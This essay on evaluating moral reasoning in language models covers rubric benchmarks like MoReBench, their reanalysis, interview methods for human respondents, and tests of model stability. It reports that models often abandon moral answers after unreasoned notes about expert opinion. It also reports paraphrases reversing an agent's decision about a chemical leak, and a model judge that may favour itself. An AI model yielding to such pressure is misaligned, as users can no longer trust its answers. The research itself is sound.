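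Models have read the standard test questions and the commentary on them, so they can imitate a good answer without understanding why it is good. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They propose writing new questions that a model cannot answer by guessing what people want to hear.

The details that matter also vary with the context. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference in either case. A test should therefore change both relevant and irrelevant details and check whether the model can tell them apart.

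The remaining challenge is pluralism, since norms differ between cultures and areas of life. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve this. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures may be needed.

An explanation gives the builder much more to check than a one-word verdict does. But asking for reasons does not by itself turn a test of performance into a test of competence, because a model can imitate a good explanation as well as a good verdict.

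### How MoReBench scores an answer

Snoswell and colleagues want models to justify their verdicts with adequate reasons, and the usual way to check this is with a rubric. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

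Each rubric has at least 20 lines, and each line is supposed to cover a single point. For example, a line might be that the answer should identify a certain consideration, explain how two considerations affect each other, or avoid recommending something illegal. The rubric's author gives each line a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and another expert reviews the whole rubric. The 1,000 rubrics contain 23,018 lines.

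A model acting as judge then decides, line by line, whether an answer meets the description. The score is the percentage of the total weight that the answer earns. An answer earns the weight of a positive line by making the point, and the weight of a negative line by avoiding the fault. If a rubric has lines weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that makes only the +3 point and avoids the fault earns 6 of the 8 available, for a score of 75.

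Chiu and colleagues mainly scored thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. For many commercial models they had only summaries of the traces, so scores are not strictly comparable between companies. On average, models met about 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against one another. The scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

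Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote longer traces, which gave them more chances to make the points on the list. When scores were corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. A builder who uses a rubric should decide in advance whether a long answer is better than a short one, since that decision can change the ranking.

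In a check that is particularly useful for unsettled cases, experts wrote careful answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful answers arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. So on this small sample, the rubrics did not favour either verdict. Even experts trying to write high-quality answers missed many of the points on other experts' lists.

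### Why a reanalysis reached a different conclusion

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this method makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write rubrics, as the human experts had, rather than discuss the dilemmas. The same judge model then checked how much of each human rubric the model-written one covered.

| Model | Share of the human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
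|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B (a small model) | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The conclusions differ partly because the tasks differ. Chiu and colleagues measured how many of the experts' points appeared in what a model wrote about a case, whereas Zhu and Lazar measured how many it could list on request. A model might be able to list the buyer's reliance on the seller's reply but not mention it when asked what she should do now. Such an omission isn't always a fault, since advice that included 23 considerations would be tedious.

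The judge also applied a looser standard to the rubrics, checking whether the same underlying moral point appeared rather than whether the text fully met the line. Mistral 7B's rubrics covered more than Gemini's, which suggests that generic lines such as "considers everyone affected" may earn a lot of credit. Scoring a rubric written for one dilemma against the human rubric for another would help test this. If the mismatched rubric still covered, say, 60%, then 89% coverage would be much less impressive.

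Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the human rubrics. They paired human and model rubric lines that made roughly the same point and had a judge score the same answers on both. The answers met the human lines 81.4% of the time and the model lines 89.4%. The human lines often included an extra requirement, such as doing something "honestly", or combined several requirements.

They then had GPT-5.4 check every human-written line in the 500 public rubrics against MoReBench's rule that a line should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for the lines that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The revisions changed 44% of the lines and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

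An easier rubric raises scores regardless of how well a model reasons, so this increase does not show that the original scores were too low. Chiu and colleagues had also asked experts to write deliberately poor and middling answers, and found that the original rubrics distinguished them from good ones. Scoring those answers with the new wordings would test whether the rewritten rubrics still do. If the poor answers also rose to nearly 90, the rewriting would have made the rubrics much less useful.

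Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound argument, and that rubrics of this kind don't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. Their results are good evidence that models can name most of the considerations experts name, but the evidence that models weigh them well is much weaker.

### When the story does not point out what matters

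All these dilemmas have already been simplified for the reader. The preprint of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who write test cases point out the relevant features without meaning to. They keep the details that matter and cut the rest, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice between two actions. Readers then assume that whatever is left must be important. This is a particular problem when a word's meaning is unsettled, because a reader who is told that "the seller lied about the accident" no longer has to decide whether it was a lie.

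The final version of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. Six models and some lay people responded to short stories by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and identifying what further information would help. About 590 other people in each experiment compared pairs of these answers without being told who or what had written them.

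With 12 published stories, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. The researchers then used 12 new stories with morally loaded language removed. According to the preprint, they also deliberately included irrelevant details. On these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people.

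The differences were modest. The analysis gave each source of answers a score β, with lay people at 0, so an assessor would prefer a model's answer to the lay one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). On identifying features, Claude scored 0.14 with the published stories, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. With the new stories it scored −0.35, which lowers that figure to about 41%.

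It's also hard to say what caused the drop, because the two experiments used different stories and different assessors, who mostly lived in North America in the first and in Britain in the second. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026), a study by largely the same team, is more optimistic. The team wanted a test that needs neither human answers nor a model judge. They reasoned that a morally sensitive model should list the same relevant features of a case after someone adds only irrelevant material, so the test can compare the two lists without anyone deciding whether they are correct.

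They had GPT-5.4 generate cases and selected 1,000 of them. They then added irrelevant details, short emotional stories from the study by Shaw and colleagues, or unrelated chat histories to these cases. Eight recent models listed the relevant features with and without the additions. To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that converts text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They calculated how closely each feature matched its nearest counterpart in the other list. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from two unrelated cases.

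This shows that the models' answers were still about the same case, but unrelated cases are a weak comparison. Suppose a model lists ten features of the car sale, and after someone adds a paragraph about the weather, it omits "he knew about the earlier accident" and repeats the other nine exactly. If the nearest match for the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. The score barely falls, even though the model has omitted perhaps the most important fact in the story. In the study, the additions changed the number of features that most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly a change of format, but say they cannot rule out a change in moral content.

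They also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. A builder could use their method to find unstable models, but would still need a rubric to judge whether a stable list is any good.

### A rubric for the car seller

This example uses the version of the story in which the seller chooses his words so that the buyer will think the car has never crashed, with the added detail that she buys it without checking its history. The question is "What should we think of the seller's reply?" A builder might start with these seven lines.

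| The answer says that | Weight | Does the line survive if "lie" is unsettled? |
|---|---|---|
| he knew about the earlier accident | +3 | Yes |
| he meant to mislead the buyer | +3 | Yes |
| the buyer relied on him | +2 | Yes |
| his statement was literally true | +1 | Yes |
| he told her the car had never been in an accident | −3 | Yes, because the story shows that he didn't say this |
| whether he lied depends on whether a true statement can be a lie | +2 | Yes, if the builder has found that both readings are admissible |
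| he lied | +3 | No, it presupposes the broad reading |

Here are two answers to compare. Model A's answer is, "He lied. He knew about the crash and worded his reply to hide it, and she bought the car because she believed him." Model B's is, "He didn't lie, because what he said was true. But he knew about the crash and worded his reply to hide it, and she bought the car because she believed him."

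With all seven lines, A earns 14 of 17 points (82%) and B earns 12 (71%). Without the last line, A earns 11 of 14 (79%) and B earns 12 (86%). The two models' answers reflect the same understanding of the seller's conduct, but the last line, about a disputed word, determines which scores higher. Without that line, B leads only because its answer also mentions that the statement was true, which A's answer could have included without a change in verdict.

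The remaining lines describe what the seller knew, meant and said, and what the buyer did as a result. They resemble the plainer questions that respondents agreed about when the builder split "Did the seller lie?" into parts. Neither model gets the two points for explaining what the verdict depends on, so the rubric can also give credit for saying that a case is open without basing the whole score on it.

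Weights can presuppose an answer too. A builder who gives three points for the seller's intention and two for the buyer's reliance implies that intention matters more. Someone who cares mainly about what happened to the buyer might reverse the weights. The builder can calculate the scores both ways and report whether the ranking changes.

Other rubric words can be as unsettled as "lie". If the last line said "he was dishonest", judges with different ideas of honest dealing would apply it differently. Even "relied on him" would be unclear if the buyer had also paid a mechanic to look at the car. Before using a rubric, the builder should have several people apply it to a few answers and replace any line that they apply differently, just as she repaired the original question.

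### Missing points and model judges

Rubrics also leave things out. Zhu and Lazar compared human rubrics with rubrics from 11 models on 100 dilemmas. On average, a model's rubric for a dilemma had about five points that the human rubric lacked, and the human rubric had about two that the model's lacked. The experts' rubrics were more likely to include effects specific to the case, while the models' rubrics were much more likely to include deception or manipulation. If an expert hadn't thought of deception in a case, a model's answer that included it would get no credit for that point under the expert's rubric.

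But not all of the extra points are substantial. The largest group, nearly half, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count these as moral considerations. For the car seller, the builder could have a few models suggest further lines and then decide for herself which belong.

Using a model as the judge is cheap, but it introduces errors. In *MoReBench*, two human experts first graded a sample of answers and agreed well with each other. Against their grades, the chosen judge scored about 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when points are wrongly given or wrongly withheld. The best judge scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

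A judge's errors matter more if they favour particular models. Kilov and colleagues cite evidence that model judges tend to prefer long answers and answers like their own. They also note that a judge needs moral sensitivity, the ability being tested, to recognise it in others. In Zhu and Lazar's search for missing considerations, GPT-5.4 judged a comparison that included itself and came first, with 4.4 unique points for every one in the human rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 was next with 2.9. Favouritism may not be the explanation, because a separate measure of similarity had to confirm each point, but a judge from another company would have made this easier to tell. A builder should have people grade a sample from every model and check whether the judge is more generous to some than to others.

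### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A model may reach a verdict in one way and then generate a different reason for it. For example, its explanation may cite a seller's intent to mislead the buyer even if that intent played no part in its verdict that the seller did wrong. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* therefore treats the reasons it collected as "expressed moral grounds", not as causes of the verdict. Thinking traces don't remove the problem. In *MoReBench*, models with better traces tended to give better final answers when scores were corrected for length, but the correlation was only 0.47 across 14 models and not statistically significant.

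The builder can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If a model's answer is that the seller did wrong because he knew about the accident, she can ask about a seller who had never heard of it. If the verdict is still "wrong" and comes with no new reason, the first verdict probably didn't depend on what the seller knew. She should run each version many times, since a single change of verdict could be chance.

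Libert and colleagues use a similar idea without asking for reasons. In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told not to intervene before a legal review. They varied how much harm the leak would do in five steps, and worded each step in five ways whose differences should not matter morally. A model may intervene at every level of harm, at none, or only above some threshold, but it should not switch back and forth as the harm increases, and the wording should not change its decision.

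None of the nine models tested behaved coherently across all three scenarios, and wording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. If a paraphrase can reverse a model's decision, the reasons the model gives probably do not fully explain that decision. The scenarios forced an immediate choice between two actions, and three cases are too few to show how common such reversals are. The method also cannot identify a model's reasons, because two models could make the same choices in every version of the story, one to prevent harm and the other to protect the company's reputation.

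## Interviewing respondents instead of polling them

Changing a fact in a story and asking again is also a good way to find out what a person means by a word. Kauppinen recommends it in place of surveys, as part of a conversation that continues until the respondent meets his conditions of competence, care and meaning. He calls this the Dialogue Model. The questioner varies the examples, points out where the respondent's answers seem to conflict, and offers different interpretations of the question, to separate what a word means from what using it would suggest.

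Kauppinen takes as his example the students in Nichols's survey who said that a psychopath really understands that hurting people is wrong. He would ask such a student to imagine someone trying to persuade a friend to become a vegetarian, and then ask whether the friend has really become convinced that eating meat is wrong if he has no inclination to stop. If the student says no, the questioner can point out that this seems inconsistent with her answer about the psychopath, and ask in what sense the psychopath "understands".

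She might reply that he knows what other people call wrong. Kauppinen describes a similar move in an older debate. In 1944 Henry Aiken wrote that he could recognise Tchaikovsky's music as good because many discerning people did, yet feel no urge to listen to it. R. M. Hare answered in 1952 that we sometimes use "good" only to report what most people or experts consider good. A respondent who says the car seller lied may also mean only that most people would call him a liar, and an interviewer can ask her whether that is all she means.

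The aim of interviewing is an answer that stays the same however many similar cases the respondent considers. Kauppinen imagines endlessly patient respondents talking to a "Super-Socrates" who never misleads them. Real conversations fall short of this, so real answers are robust only to a degree. He also admits that the process is "never free of the danger of leading the witness".

In Kauppinen's Reflection Model, a competent speaker does the same work alone. He thinks this is usually enough, because she has learned the word's rules through years of use, even if she can't state them. But he concedes that unbiased reflection is hard and that reflecting can destroy the knowledge it draws on. Many philosophers have thought about a case for so long that they no longer trust their own reaction to it. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias doubt that either dialogue or reflection avoids bias, and an experiment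 could help settle whether they do.

### Four groups

The builder randomly assigns English speakers to four groups. All four groups read the version of the story in which the seller chooses his words to make the buyer think the car has never crashed.

- The survey group answers "Did the seller lie?" and does nothing else.
- The solo group answers, works through some related cases alone, writes down reasons, and answers again.
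- In one interviewed group, the interviewer goes through the same cases with each person and presses towards "he lied".
- In the other interviewed group, the interviewer presses towards "he didn't lie".

A neutral interviewer would be better, but the builder cannot check that an interviewer is neutral. If she has interviewers press in opposite directions, she can at least measure how much the pressure affects the answers. Interviewers may press only by raising relevant cases and asking about apparent conflicts. They may not give their own opinion, report what most people think or add facts to the story.

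| Case | Usual verdict | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The seller says "It has never been in an accident", knowing that it has | Lied | Checking competence |
| An owner who knows of no accident says the same thing | Didn't lie | Checking competence |
| The seller says "I have never had an accident in it" | Disputed | The case under study |
| Jacob tries to deceive the agents, but what he says happens to be true | Lied | Challenging "he didn't lie, because what he said was true" |
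| A woman packs a suitcase so that her neighbours will think she is going away | Didn't lie | Challenging "he lied, because he meant to mislead" |
| Dennis, who is going to the party, says "I have to work" | Disputed | Checking whether she treats similar replies alike |

Every interview follows the same script:

1. The respondent retells the story, and the interviewer corrects any factual mistakes.
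2. She gives a verdict on each case, with a reason for her verdict on the seller.
3. The interviewer points out an apparent conflict between two of her verdicts. She may change either one, state a rule that fits both or deny that they conflict.
4. The interviewer asks whether it is contradictory to say "he didn't lie, but he is to blame for misleading her", and whether she is reporting her own use of "lie" or other people's.
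5. She writes down her final verdict where the interviewer can't see it. The options are "he lied", "he didn't lie" and "it could go either way".

If a respondent already gives the verdict the interviewer is pressing for, the interviewer asks for more examples, so that all the interviews are about the same length.

Suppose a woman says the seller didn't lie because what he said was true. An interviewer pushing her to say he lied reminds her that Jacob's statement was also true, and that she called him a liar. She could give up her verdict on the seller, or she could reply that Jacob, unlike the seller, believed he was saying something false. By improving her reason in this way, she would show that her verdict follows a rule. Someone who says the seller lied because he meant to mislead can answer the suitcase case similarly, by adding that the seller misled the buyer with what he said.

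The script includes a check for each of Kauppinen's conditions. The builder checks for competence using the plain lie and the honest mistake. The narrow and broad readings of "lie" agree on both cases, so this check doesn't favour either reading. She checks for care using the retelling, the comparison of cases and a written retest a week later. She checks meaning using the questions about blame and about whose usage the respondent is reporting.

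### When to stop and what to record

An interview ends when the respondent has kept the same verdict on the seller through three consecutive challenges or follow-up questions. If that hasn't happened after six challenges or questions, or after half an hour, the interviewer records the verdict as unstable.

The rule for when to stop asking must be the same for both verdicts. If respondents choose between two verdicts with equal probability each time, an interviewer who asks up to five times and stops when she hears the verdict she wants will get it from about 97% of them (1 − 0.5⁵).

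The builder should keep a recording of each interview, the interviewer's name and assigned direction, the order of the cases, every verdict, and whatever came just before each change of verdict. Someone who doesn't know the aim of the study should mark where the interviewer broke the rules. Respondents who changed a verdict should say whether their first answer was a mistake or whether they have decided to use the word differently. A respondent who has merely adopted the interviewer's definition hasn't corrected a mistake in the way that someone reminded to carry a digit in a sum has.

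### What the results would show

Here are three invented outcomes, with the percentage in each group whose final verdict is "he lied".

| Outcome | Survey | Solo | Pressed towards "he lied" | Pressed towards "he didn't lie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on one verdict | 60 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Convergence on a split | 60 | 61 | 62 | 59 |
| Divergence | 60 | 61 | 80 | 41 |

If the groups converge on one verdict, the builder has good evidence for the label "lied", since people reached it whichever way the interviewer pushed them. The survey would then have understated how much people agree. But all three groups that reconsidered saw the same cases, so a one-sided selection could have moved them all in the same direction.

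When the groups end up divided in the same proportions as the survey, careful people still disagree. If most individuals also kept their original verdicts, Kauppinen would infer that the two sides have different concepts. The builder should then treat the item as unsettled and record both readings.

Divergence is harder to interpret because unsettled usage and deference to the interviewer predict the same percentages. If usage is unsettled, competent speakers can accept either reading when someone gives them a reason to, so interviews that argue for opposite readings will lead them to different answers. But people who defer to an interviewer will also diverge, even if "lie" clearly covers the case.

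To separate them, the builder can have interviewers press some extra respondents about the plain lie. If a fifth of them then deny it was a lie, the interviewers are leading them. The retest also helps, since people who gave in out of politeness may go back to their first answer. Neither check is conclusive, because people are easier to lead when they are unsure, whether because the word is unsettled or because the case is complicated.

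The solo group tests Kauppinen's claim that reflection is usually enough. If that group stayed at 60% while both interviewed groups rose to 80%, conversation would be producing a change that people don't reach by reflecting alone.

### The cost in people

Suppose the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 60% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two groups of equal size, each group needs

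n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75 and p̄ is their average. This gives about 152, or 608 people in all. The 304 interviews would take up to 152 hours at half an hour each. If she compares the survey group with each of the others and corrects for making three comparisons, she needs about 203 people per group.

Detecting a large divergence takes fewer people. About 41 in each interviewed group would be enough to tell 75% from 45%. Showing that two groups agree takes far more. If 152 people in each group end at 62% and 60%, the true figure for the first group could still be anywhere from 9 points below the second to 13 points above it. Reducing the margin of error to about 5 points either way would take around 740 people per group.

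A builder can't interview people about every item, but she could interview them about a few words that affect many items, such as "lie" and "harm", and use surveys for the rest.

### Interviews by chatbot

A chatbot can do the interviewing more cheaply. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and discussed what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If participants offered a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing it protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then drafted a "values card" listing what the participant paid attention to in such choices, which the participant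 could edit. About 97% of participants reached the stage of having a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

Interviewing respondents can reveal differences that a single word hides. In one of the paper's illustrations, "honesty" splits into several values, including matching what you say to the strength of your evidence and noticing how your words could be misinterpreted. The car seller noticed how his words could be misinterpreted and took advantage of it.

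Participants also read three stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links between them. Each link means a majority considered one value wiser than the other in a particular context.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, but people whom the chatbot had gently led might feel that way too. GPT-4 also wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard a case for only one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to model bias. Giving half of the participants a story about the opposite change would show how much the stories affect their answers, and using interviewers with opposing leanings would similarly show how much the interviewer does.

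Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a model as a mediator instead. Their system, the Habermas Machine, reads group members' opinions on a social or political issue, drafts a statement for the whole group and revises it in response to their criticisms. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. Groups were less divided after mediation, but not after members had simply read one another's opinions, which helps to separate the effect of mediation from that of hearing other views. The Knight First Amendment Institute's review of such systems, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well they perform.

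This kind of agreement is weak evidence about a concept, because Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval. A group divided over whether the car seller lied might endorse "he should have been more open with her", which doesn't settle that question.

### Which questions to ask

An interviewer also needs to know which missing facts to ask about. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to ask questions whose answers could change a moral verdict. Given "offering someone a cup of coffee", the model should prefer "Who did you offer it to?" to "When did you offer it?", because it's fine to offer coffee to a colleague but not to a toddler.

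During training, the system writes a question, and another model generates two answers, one supporting the usual verdict and one weakening it. Delphi then judges the situation with each answer added, assigning probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good". The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so it is higher when the two answers lead to more different judgements. On 500 test situations, people rated more of this system's questions relevant and informative than those of the four alternatives.

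Pyatkin and colleagues had five crowd workers each write an example question for each of 6,425 situations. They told the workers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because a question like "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" is leading. The same advice suits the car seller interviews, where "What did he want her to think?" is better than "Was he trying to trick her?"

The method is for finding missing facts. Even when the story states what the seller knew and intended, people may disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie, and learning more about the car won't resolve that disagreement.

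### Longer questioning is not always better

In Drucker and Mahowald's *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models try to define a word through dialogue. One proposes a counterexample to the current definition, another repairs the definition, and they repeat. The study covers 20 concepts, from "sandwich" to "forgive". For lying, the starting definition is "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true".

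Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics (the two researchers and three graduate students) judged 60 of the counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. One model objected to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity, because a rural family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. Both the people and Opus rejected the objection, since two miles can be close in the country. Opus and one person counted children's make-believe without rules as a game, but the other four people did not.

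People would disagree about the car seller in a similar way. He believed what he said, so he didn't lie by the starting definition. He is therefore a counterexample if "lie" is read broadly, but not if it is read narrowly. When a word is unsettled, people will also disagree about which counterexamples succeed.

Three older models also took turns for 50 rounds. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the definitions grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Some definitions never settled. When Opus played against itself, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added and removed about four times per chain.

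These results come from models questioning models, and a model also graded the definitions. Drucker and Mahowald point out that human philosophers improve their analyses over long periods. Still, the results suggest keeping an interview short and writing the challenges in advance. An interviewer who continues after running out of good objections will start using bad ones, which can mislead the respondent into changing her verdict.

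### Interviewing the model

The builder could also use this script to interview a language model. If the model keeps its verdict through every challenge, or changes it in response to a real conflict, its view would seem robust. But it might instead be responding to what the interviewer appears to want.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 items from ETHICS, each with two possible answers. They then added a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one answer. The table gives averages for the most strongly worded notes.

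| Questions and instructions | Gave up a correct answer after a misleading note | Gave up a wrong answer after a helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, ordinary instructions | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral, ordinary instructions | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, told to reason first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Moral, told to judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

Kim and Flanigan divide each model's rate in the right-hand column by its rate in the middle column. The ratio averages 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones under ordinary instructions. They conclude that on moral questions the models can't distinguish good pressure from bad.

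This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because the models' moral answers matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time before any note, which is no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" notes both simply contradict its answer, and it should change its answer equally often in response to each. The ratio would then be about 1 even for a model that weighed every note sensibly by its own standards. The low score is also odd, since leading models agreed with people on most ETHICS items in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Converting the items to two options may have made the questions unclear.

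For interviews, the more important finding is that a note with no argument in it changed more than a third of the models' moral answers. The rate ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o mini. All nine models are now old, so a builder would have to measure the rate again for the model she is testing.

Telling the models to judge independently also made them more stable, roughly halving the changes in both directions. A builder could therefore make a model's views look robust by telling it to ignore other people's opinions. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the pressure. In about 82% of a sample of moral cases where a model had given in to a misleading note, another model judged that the note had become part of the argument.

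To interpret a model's change of verdict on the car seller, the builder needs several comparisons, each run many times in new conversations:

- She asks the model to reconsider, without giving it anything new to consider.
- She claims that experts disagree with it, without giving a reason.
- She presents the suitcase or Jacob case in neutral words, without hinting at the answer she wants.
- She presses in both directions, on plain lies and honest mistakes as well as on the disputed case.
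- She sets out all the cases in a new conversation and checks whether the verdict matches the one at the end of the interview.

Suppose a model's first verdict is "he lied", and she runs each comparison 100 times. The model changes its verdict in 8 runs when she only asks it to reconsider, in 31 when she claims that experts disagree, and in 35 when she presents the suitcase case. The suitcase case changes the verdict far more often than the simple request does, but in only 4 more runs than the empty claim about experts. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 13, so a gap of 4 is no evidence that the model responded to the argument. If the figures were 5 for the empty claim and 60 for the suitcase case, the content of the case would clearly have mattered. But if the empty claim also gets the model to deny that a plain lie was a lie, she shouldn't draw any conclusion from its changed verdicts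 about the car seller.
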